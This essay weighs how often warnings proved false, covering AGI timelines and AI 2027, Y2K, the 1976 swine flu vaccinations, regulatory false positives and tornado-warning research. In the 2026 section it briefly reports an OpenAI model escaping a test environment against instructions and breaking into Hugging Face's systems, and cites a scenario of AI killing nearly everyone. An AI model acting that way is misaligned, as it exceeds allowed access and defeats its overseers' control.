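Most complaints about crying wolf concern forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. The most famous of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario co-written by Alexander and published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes this passage at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and then explains why he doubts it.

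Many readers took the title as the date of the apocalypse, so the authors added a note. They had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032, meaning they thought it would probably arrive after 2027. As with RCP8.5, people treated a scenario as a forecast despite its designers' caveats, although here the title caused much of the confusion.

The dated statements by prominent figures look like this:

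| Who and when | What they said | Ability or harm | Date runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, on children conceived in 2022 | "A fair chance" of seeing kindergarten | Harm | 2027–28 |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Ability | 2043 |
| Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Two years from something "we could lose control over" | Ability | 2027 |
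| Musk, December 2025 | AGI could arrive in 2026 | Ability | End of 2026 |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Harm | About 2030 |

Tegmark's statement comes from *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (*The Atlantic*, 2025), and Musk's from INET's *Russell's Teapot*. None of the dates has passed, though Musk's will pass in a few weeks, so accusations that Hinton has already raised a false alarm are premature by up to 17 years.

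Forecasters have changed their dates for AGI a great deal. In early 2025, after OpenAI released models that reason step by step before answering, many expected AGI soon. Later that year, forecasts moved to even later dates than before those models came out, according to Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after heavy hype, and it disappointed many users. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", and later that year wrote that "timelines keep expanding", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025).

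These skeptics said the forecasts had failed before any of the predicted dates had arrived. The longer trend toward earlier dates also counted against their argument. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in 2025 that a "short" timeline used to mean decades, whereas now some people consider a single decade long. A forecaster who always postponed the date would resemble the people who answered every missed earthquake with "not yet". Dates that move in both directions suggest that forecasters are responding to evidence, but swings this large within a year also suggest that their dates are not very reliable.

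### The fear of losing trust

People who fear AI worried about false alarms well before Sacks's post. In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them discuss strategy, warned that they might have won attention too soon. Leading scientists and politicians had begun to take extinction seriously, but the contributor thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. The contributor feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, "like Limits to Growth all over again", just as the real danger was approaching, and advised saying plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and working with people concerned about AI's present harms.

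One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the early warnings foolish. Another answered that impressive, useful systems would make people less willing to believe in the danger, because they would have seen the benefits and none of the predicted harm. The first commenter has been right about the progress so far, and the second has a point about the harm.

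Hastings-Woodhouse also advised people to stress their uncertainty and make fewer forecasts with specific dates. She added that if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf. Some of her readers objected to hedging. One argued that politicians don't act on cautious language, and another, who put the chance of doom at about 90%, was willing to look foolish if it never came.

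The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the damage goes beyond trust. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who said AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that it could not do without the companies' products. He also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", mainly because they failed to foresee how politicians would behave.

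Many of the people who had issued warnings were less worried. In December 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely published interviews with prominent figures in the movement in *MIT Technology Review*, and introduced them in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* on Obsolete. Most of the people he spoke to had lengthened their timelines slightly, and one said, "Thank God we have more time." The computer scientist Stuart Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that AGI would matter enormously even if it took up to 30 years. That position is reasonable, but the people who warned most loudly of two- or three-year timelines had not made it easy for the public to hear it.

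There is little sign so far that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's September 2026 post passed 100 million views after three years of similar warnings. But people can view and share a warning without believing it.

### What happened in 2026

AI improved so fast during 2026 that the skeptics' own forecasts came under scrutiny. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the historian Rutger Bregman applies the argument from past failures to the skeptics themselves. He writes that he used to agree with them until he noticed that they had been wrong about almost everything, while the people who sounded crazy had assumed that progress would continue and had been right.

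Bregman's main example is the technology critic Ed Zitron, who called generative AI a "dead-end technology" in 2024. The engineer Dan Luu checked Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, and by Bregman's count 25 of the 26 were wrong. Luu's check is more credible because he had earlier examined the predictions of well-known futurists, including the AI enthusiast Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong too. Bregman is less balanced. He compares a skeptic with a notably bad record to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 correctly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by 2026. Choosing a forecaster because he turned out to be right biases the comparison, just as choosing predictions because they failed does.

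The evidence of progress does not depend on that choice. In October OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. AI led 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in March and 26% in August.

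Several skeptical arguments have held up poorly. Pessimists Archive doubted in 2023 that anyone was close to building superhuman AI, and Landau-Taylor wrote in April 2026 that current technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilization. Marcus argued in 2025 that AGI within two or three years did not pass the "sniff test", citing models that could not count letters or follow the rules of chess. He added that talk of AGI risk would become relevant only if AI could outcompete human scientists, and he saw no evidence of that outside menial work, though there is now plenty, at least in mathematics.

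The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Bregman's reading is that the world is running five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

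Being ahead on ability is much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. For that to happen, a very capable AI must also act against people, and they must fail to stop it. When CNN asked how this might happen, Coxon cited an OpenAI model that had escaped a test environment, against its instructions, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball was unimpressed, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The episode is evidence that models can do dangerous things their makers forbade, but it is weak evidence that nobody could have stopped this one.

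Forecasts of less dramatic harms have had more time to fail. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2026 that each burst of alarm about AI destroying jobs had so far been false, because AI had not had a detectable negative effect on employment, though he allowed that this could change. AI's abilities can thus improve quickly for years before a predicted harm appears, if it ever does, so the absence of the harm does not prove that the abilities are lacking.

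The AI Futures Project's new forecast of AI ability will be easy to check by January 2028, provided that nobody slows development down. If AI researchers still have their jobs by then, that forecast will have been wrong, but the prediction in the darker ending of the scenario won't be due for another two and a half years.

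## Counting past warnings: how many were false

People who argue about past warnings mostly cite examples, but a few researchers have tried to count how many were false, with very different results. In one collection of climate predictions, all 48 whose dates had passed were wrong. In a collection of 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment, the researchers agreed that only four were false. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases and what they required before calling a warning false.

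### Predictions of climate apocalypse

Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, gathered 79 predictions that public figures had made since 1970. They found the predictions online and read the original texts. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired, and none of those had come true. This is probably the study Lomborg had in mind when he wrote that every doomsday forecast whose date had passed was false.

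A record of 0 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now?* that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. A smaller catastrophe would leave witnesses, so the failures do count for something, but for less than 48 separate tests would, because many climate warnings concern the same few disasters and one uneventful decade can refute a dozen of them at once. If some of the 48 were deadlines for action, like Noel Brown's, the passing of the date doesn't show that the warning was false.

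The study's more useful findings are that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other speakers did, and that predictions mentioning it had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. They also think that climate scientists who try to present a united front may make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility.

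This finding is also a reason for caution about the sample. If hedged predictions are harder to find online, a search will tend to find the confident ones, and more of those come from people who aren't scientists. The collection is therefore a better guide to the warnings the public heard than to what climate researchers expected. Hausfather and colleagues, who started from published climate models, found a much better record.

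### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published a volume of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. Steven Milloy, who later helped compile the 2019 list of failed predictions, was a source for 15 of the cases.

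*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter Hansen and Tickner wrote for the agency in 2013, defines a regulatory false positive by two conditions. Regulators must have suspected that an activity posed a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they borrowed from climate science. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national ones, and on journal articles where no review existed.

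| Verdict | Cases | Share (rounded) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | 13% | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

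"Too narrow a definition" means the critics had dismissed one danger and overlooked others. Some argued, for instance, that neither the risk to people living near nuclear plants nor the risk of accidents justified halting construction, but they left out radioactive waste and the cost of nuclear electricity. In the trade-off cases, removing one risk could create another. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so American regulators lowered the permitted amount instead of banning them.

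One of the four accepted false positives is the American swine flu vaccination of 1976. Another is a 1971 decision by the US Department of Agriculture to have more corn planted, because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest again. The disease did return, but it did far less damage, probably because of the weather. A third is the cancer warning that the US government required in 1977 on the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people.

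The remaining case is food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The regulators approved no further foods for irradiation until the 1980s, although a World Health Organization review in 1981 found the method safe for consumers. Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable on the evidence of the time.

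### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. Experts also knew that new strains tended to appear at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next.

Some flu researchers thought major epidemics came every eleven years. From the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968, they concluded that another might come in 1977. But eleven years after 1968 is 1979, so the pattern fitted less well than they thought.

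In March, advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met to discuss the next season's vaccines. Most wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this option, although by some accounts the agency's director, David Sencer, and a few members talked it over during a break. They rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

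On 24 March President Gerald Ford met leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later.

The gamble was a good one on the figures he had. The 1957 pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion and 70,000 lives, and the 1968 pandemic about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could prevent all the economic damage of a similar pandemic, the program would pay for itself whenever the chance of one was higher than:

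135 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 1.9% for a pandemic like that of 1957

135 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 3.5% for a pandemic like that of 1968

No vaccine works that well, but even one that prevented a quarter of the damage would have been worth buying if the chance of that damage was at least about one in seven. This estimate leaves out any lives saved and any harm from the vaccine.

The program did not change when new evidence emerged. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The program's scientists reportedly knew of the British results, and Sencer said they reconsidered the program three times.

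About 40 million of the 200 million Americans had the injection. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, including six deaths. The disease struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million of the rest. For 40 million people, that implies:

40,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 200 cases

40,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 400 cases

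Without the vaccine, a group that size would have had fewer than 40. The CDC suspended the program, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Federal health officials had spent over $100 million, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed and probably cost the government about another $100 million. The country did gain a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome from the program.

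Ford's officials were right to take the Fort Dix outbreak seriously, and the vaccine was worth making. But they gave it to 40 million healthy people before anyone had found a second outbreak. If they had stored it, the false alarm would have cost money but killed no one, though storing it would have been much riskier if the virus had returned.

### Recounting the cases

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox liked the idea of the 2007 study by Hansen and colleagues but not how they carried it out. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he objected that they labeled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. They also took assumptions about how much contaminated soil children might swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin,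 a toxic chemical, were justified. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk can count as real by such criteria, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

Hansen and Tickner admit that classification is partly subjective and invite others to repeat the exercise with their 88 cases. Here is what happens to the total as the definition gets looser:

| What counts as a false alarm | Cases | Share of 88 |
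|---|---|---|
| Only the four accepted cases | 4 | 5% |
| Also alarms that led to no regulation | 15 | 17% |
| Also half of the unresolved cases | 31 | 35% |
| Also all the unresolved cases | 47 | 53% |
| Also half of the "real" risks, in case Cox is right about them | 61 | 69% |

Adding the alarms that didn't lead to regulation makes sense if the question is about warnings. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, but large studies later found none. No government stopped offering the vaccine, so the case doesn't meet Hansen and Tickner's test, but it was plainly a false alarm, and vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell because of it. At least one of the eleven alarms was true, since the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women.

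The 32 unresolved cases affect the count of false alarms most. Hansen and Tickner are right that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, but evidence of safety is very hard to get. They note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A harmless product can therefore stay unresolved for decades, and some of the 32 are surely false alarms.

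The critics do badly too. Even in the last row, 14 of the cases they chose as examples of needless alarm were real dangers. They had dismissed the damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. My guess is that a fair count would be between 17% and 53%, but nobody has rechecked the unresolved cases.

These percentages don't measure the share of all warnings that were false, because the list includes only warnings that someone had alleged were false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with cases in which governments failed to act. They may be right, but their study can't show it, because they did not count the failures to act in the same way. They would need to follow, say, every health warning that reached regulators in a given decade to its outcome.

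They also say that the harm from false positives was mainly economic, apart from the deaths in 1976. That conclusion depends on which cases they included. The 88 cases leave out India's sterilization campaign, which a false alarm about famine helped to justify.

### What the lists leave out

Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, of which 80 are false and 20 are true. A critic of alarmism searches for failed predictions, finds 30 and reports that all the warnings on the list were false. An environmental agency searches for disasters that followed ignored warnings, finds 10 and reports that all the warnings on its list were true. Both lists are accurate, but nobody could work out from either one that 80% of the warnings issued were false.

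The critic will miss warnings that came true, because people don't remember them as predictions of doom, and the agency will miss scares that faded, because they left no disaster to investigate. The agency's 2001 volume contained no false alarms, while the 2019 list contained only false alarms.

Praise for people who correctly predicted a disaster has the same flaw, because journalists usually look for them after it has happened. *The Forecaster's Dilemma*, a summary of research on how to judge forecasts of extreme events, warns that such an accurate prediction does not necessarily mean that the forecaster or the method is better.

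In October 2025 the blogger algon33 published *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay arguing that several old fears now seen as silly came true. According to the essay, machines did put textile workers out of work, coffeehouses did threaten the social order, and books did weaken memory. Few people now recite long poems by heart, for example. The essay concedes that the people who gave these warnings exaggerated and missed the benefits, which it considers larger than the harms. But people in the past might not have agreed, because they valued some of the things that disappeared.

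The essay is a good correction to the lazy claim that old warnings were always absurd, but as a count it is no better than the 2019 list. It counts a warning that coffeehouses would destroy society as correct because a much smaller disruption followed, just as Ebell counted a conditional guess about a highway as a flat prediction. One reader replied that picking examples where the doomers were right is a poor way to judge any particular warning, and listed some where they were wrong, including a prediction that the Rapture would come a few weeks before the reply. Another pointed out that the essay's examples are warnings of moral or cultural decline. Such warnings often come partly true, whereas predictions of the end of the world have not.

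The first reader's list of false alarms also included the Y2K computer bug, and other readers immediately disagreed.

### Was Y2K a false alarm?

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. The worst forecasts were about "embedded systems", the chips inside elevators, aircraft and factory equipment. Some people expected the end of the world as they knew it if enough of these chips failed at midnight. By one estimate, governments and companies worldwide spent as much as $500 billion on repairs.

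The Y2K computer bug caused very little disruption. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate's special committee on the problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with a spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong futures exchange. The committee judged that the estimated $100 billion spent on the problem in the United States had been necessary.

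The economist John Quiggin, who had been skeptical before the date, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations was wasted, and that for most systems the sensible policy was "fix on failure", meaning to repair faults as they appeared. His best evidence comes from places that did little. The OECD (1998), an organization of mostly rich countries, had warned that many countries were only just starting full-scale repairs. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travelers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around the new year. Italy was fine, and so were the many small businesses and schools that had made no preparations.

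Defenders of the spending have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that the governments and large companies of Italy and Spain had not ignored the problem but had been less public about it. According to the Senate committee, countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and multinational companies had repaired their own sites and pushed their hosts to prepare. Some organizations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others had extra staff ready to run things by hand.

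Some failures also went unreported. The committee noted that 32 countries had declared no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, says in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were simply embarrassed.

These replies explain part of the calm, but they also support Quiggin's argument. If Italy could copy the solutions late and cheaply, he asks, why shouldn't Australia have done the same? And a national blackout would have been obvious even if organisations hid smaller failures, such as billing errors, out of embarrassment.

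Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner, a consulting firm, expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in the next year, and nearly twice as many to occur later. Since no critical system failed in 1999, he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. Repairs may have prevented failures in 1999, but he answers that some organizations had entered their 2000 financial year badly prepared and had no serious trouble.

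The fears about embedded chips were a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. The drop seems to reflect better measurement rather than repairs, because most of the chips could not be fixed without scrapping the equipment around them.

Software in large organizations is a different matter. When Quiggin looked back after 25 years in *Y2K*, programmers replied with faults they had found themselves. One who had worked on software for medical laboratories said the team had caught errors that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients. Another post, also titled *Y2K* and written by a specialist in programming tools, similarly reports that a good deal of critical infrastructure failed in testing before the date. Quiggin accepts that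 systems such as GPS needed repair, but objects to treating office microwaves with the same urgency.

For large organizations with old software, Y2K was at least partly an averted harm, because repairs removed real faults. There is no estimate of what would have happened without the repairs, since neither Australia nor the United States weighed the costs of its program against the benefits afterwards. Managers had little reason to ask for an estimate. Quiggin points out that anyone who had recommended waiting would have been blamed for a failure, while anyone who had spent too much could say the spending had prevented one.

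### Acid rain and ozone

Researchers studied acid rain much more carefully. In the 1980s people worried that sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel were returning to the ground as acid and harming lakes, forests and human health. Two of the books from which Hansen and Tickner took cases said acid rain posed little or no threat in America. But Congress had paid for a ten-year research program, which in 1996 published an assessment of what the pollution controls cost and achieved.

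The assessment did not fully support either side. Most forests had no known damage, but acid had harmed some sensitive ones, especially the high spruce and fir forests of the eastern United States. That damage might have spread if pollution had not fallen. The broad alarm about forests was exaggerated, but the warning about vulnerable ones was correct, and people probably prevented some of the harm by cutting pollution. Counting the warning as simply true or false would leave out part of this result.

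The ozone warning holds up better. One of the same books, published in 1994, dismissed the danger to the ozone layer seven years after governments had agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Measurements show that chlorine from those chemicals stopped rising in the upper atmosphere in the 1990s and has since declined. Scientists can therefore compare the ozone layer with modeled estimates of what would have happened if chlorine had kept rising.

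## Field studies: do people stop responding after false alarms

Researchers have mostly used American tornado warnings to study how people respond to a warning after earlier false alarms.

### Why tornadoes make a good test

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the National Weather Service issued around 3,500 warnings a year between 1996 and 2004, so people in tornado-prone areas have had many chances to lose trust in them. False alarms are also easy to identify, because each warning covers a specific area and period.

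The false alarm ratio also varies by place, so researchers can compare people who have lived with many false alarms to people who have lived with few. Over a five-year period, every tornado warning in some southeastern counties was a false alarm, while a few others had no false alarms.

False alarms are expensive even if nobody loses trust. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, valued the time Americans spent under tornado warnings at $3.02 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. Since 74.4% of warnings in 2004 were false alarms, their share would be roughly:

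0.744 × $3.02 billion ≈ $2.2 billion a year

This assumes that everyone under a warning stops what they are doing. If only half do, the cost is half as large.

### Do more people die where false alarms are common?

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people in places where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in the local share of false alarms, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

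Their 2010 chapter explains the method in detail. For each tornado, they took all the warnings issued in that state over the previous 12 months and calculated the share that were false alarms. They then estimated how casualties varied with this ratio, after allowing for the tornado's strength, the hour and month, the length of its path, and the number of mobile homes and other characteristics of the counties it hit. In this version, the ratio has a coefficient of 0.784 for deaths and a standard deviation of 0.117:

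e^(0.784 × 0.117) ≈ 1.10

That is 10% more deaths. Tornadoes killed about 59 Americans a year between 1996 and 2006, so the same rise in the ratio everywhere would mean about six more deaths a year. The estimate's standard error implies a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 1% to 19%.

The main weakness of the analysis is that only 347 of the nearly 21,000 tornadoes in the data killed anyone, and 41 of those accounted for half of all the deaths, so a few storms can distort the figures. Tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' warning killed 57% more people than tornadoes with no warning. Sutter and Simmons suspect that this is an anomaly, produced by a handful of deadly tornadoes that forecasters had given good notice of. In 1987, for example, a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, 22 minutes after the warning. They lived in an immigrant community and watched Spanish-language networks that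 didn't broadcast the warning.

A few storms could exaggerate the effect of false alarms, just as they can make long warnings look deadly. The economists got similar results when they calculated the false-alarm ratio for television markets or forecast office areas, and over two years instead of one. This suggests that their choice of area and period didn't produce the result, but every version includes the same deadly tornadoes. The result for injuries is more reliable because nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone.

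Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by issuing more warnings or fewer, because the benefit of catching more tornadoes and the harm from more false alarms were about equal. Forecasters have since moved toward fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which meant missing more tornadoes, and quoted Simmons as seeing merit in the change.

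### What people did when the warning came

Casualty figures are only indirect evidence, because they don't record whether anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each. They compared the answers with the official false alarm ratio for each county.

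The people interviewed had little idea of the local false alarm ratio. When asked how often false alarms happened in their area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, though the official ratio was above 50% in most of these areas. People in counties with a higher ratio did not give noticeably higher answers after the researchers allowed for other differences.

They did behave differently, however. Each additional percentage point in the county's ratio lowered the odds that a person took any protective action, with a coefficient of −0.020. For a difference of ten points:

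e^(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82

The odds of responding were therefore about 18% lower. If 80 out of 100 people respond to a warning in one county, the model predicts that about 77 would respond in a similar county whose ratio is ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell more, by about 39%. People without a family emergency plan were also less likely to act, by about as much as the model predicts for a 38-point increase in the ratio.

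Oddly, the actual false alarm ratio predicted people's behavior, but their impression of it did not. People may pick up a local habit of ignoring sirens without thinking of the warnings as unreliable. It is also possible that some other difference between the counties, rather than the false alarms, explains the result.

The second possibility is hard to rule out, because the 804 people came from only 17 events. Everyone interviewed after the same event had the same county false alarm ratio, so the study has far fewer than 804 independent comparisons. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. In most cases a tornado had just struck, which may have made false alarms seem rare. Trainor and colleagues call their finding the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between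 the false alarm ratio and protective behavior, but urge "significant caution" in interpreting it.

### The surveys in the Southeast

Most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states in July and August 2016. Two of their four surveys were for people in mobile homes. They used zip codes to match respondents to their county's warning record.

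These respondents also thought false alarms were much rarer than they were. They put the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%. The correlation between the perceived and actual ratios was almost zero (0.013 in one pair of surveys and 0.009 in the other).

The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action, and a higher *perceived* ratio went with slightly more action. Each extra point went with about 0.8% higher odds of acting, or about 8% for ten points. People who considered the warnings more accurate were also more likely to act. This is confusing, since someone who thinks warnings are usually accurate should not also think false alarms are common, but the two answers were almost unrelated. Both questions may partly measure attention. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms,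 have more confidence in the alerts and be readier to take shelter.

Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, 38% said they would second-guess it, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Looking for more information could be dangerous, because in the years after forecasters installed Doppler radar, they gave an average of less than ten minutes' notice of a tornado.

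Some of the reasons people gave for not acting could reflect a cry-wolf effect. The most common reason, given by 1,341 people, was that they hadn't believed the storm was a threat. Another 868 said previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, and 459 hadn't believed the alert was accurate. Previous experience may mean repeated false alarms, but it may also mean knowing that storms usually pass to the north.

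Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be "overblown" and advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measured different things:

| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tornadoes, 1986–2004 | 804 phone interviews, 2008–10 | 4,162 online responses, 2016 |
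| Area for the ratio | Mainly the state | County | County |
| Period for the ratio | One or two years | About three years | Five years |
| Outcome | Deaths and injuries | Action in a recent storm | Action people recalled from a past tornado |
| Where the ratio was higher | More casualties | Less action | No clear difference |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of interviews. In Trainor and colleagues' results, a false alarm ratio ten points higher goes with odds of acting 0.71 to 0.94 times as high. In the first pair of southeastern surveys, the range is 0.97 to 1.15. But Trainor and colleagues' range is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the small number of counties in their data.

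Differences in measurement could account for much of the rest. The average county in the southeastern surveys had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. With 12 warnings, a single tornado changes the false alarm ratio from 100% to 92%, which means many of the differences between these counties were luck. Such random error makes a real effect look smaller. Lim and colleagues' respondents were also recalling a tornado that could have happened years earlier, and people who ignore a warning are probably more likely to forget it.

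The studies' results may differ mainly because the researchers handled states differently. Lim and colleagues controlled for the state where each person lived, so they were essentially comparing people within the same state. Simmons and Sutter relied heavily on differences between states, and Trainor and colleagues compared counties from Oklahoma to the Bronx. If people lose faith because of what they hear on statewide news, Lim and colleagues' southeastern analysis would have removed most of the effect. But if states with many false alarms have more deaths for some unrelated reason, Lim and colleagues were right to control for state, and the other two studies are misleading.

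In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey and found that people who considered the warning system inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Unlike the other surveys, this one found that people's impressions partly followed the actual record. It counted misses as well as false alarms as errors, so a forecaster who became more cautious about issuing warnings could lose trust too. The study's weakness is that it recorded only what people said they would do.

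False alarms plausibly make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, but the evidence suggests the effect is modest. Even in the studies that found it, most people in places with many false alarms kept responding.

### What people count as a false alarm

All these studies assume that the official false alarm ratio measures something people experience, but many people don't define a false alarm in the official way. Trainor and colleagues asked people for their definitions. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, because someone was mistaken or even lying. A further 7% described a test or a faulty siren, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm, because they thought a tornado warning always has a reason.

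Many people judge a warning by whether it was justified, not by whether a tornado touched down. If a storm rotates violently overhead without producing a tornado, the Weather Service counts the warning as a false alarm, but a resident who saw the sky may feel they narrowly escaped. This could be one reason people think false alarms are so rare.

Another reason may be that the Weather Service doesn't announce afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, so people have to work it out for themselves, and some don't bother. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were less common, but it is unclear whether trust made them more forgiving or a good impression of the warnings led them to trust the forecasters.

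If people did count only what they saw, their ratio would be far higher than the official one. Until October 2007 a tornado warning covered an entire county. The typical county struck by tornadoes has an area of about 1,000 square miles, and the average tornado damages 0.3 square miles:

0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0003

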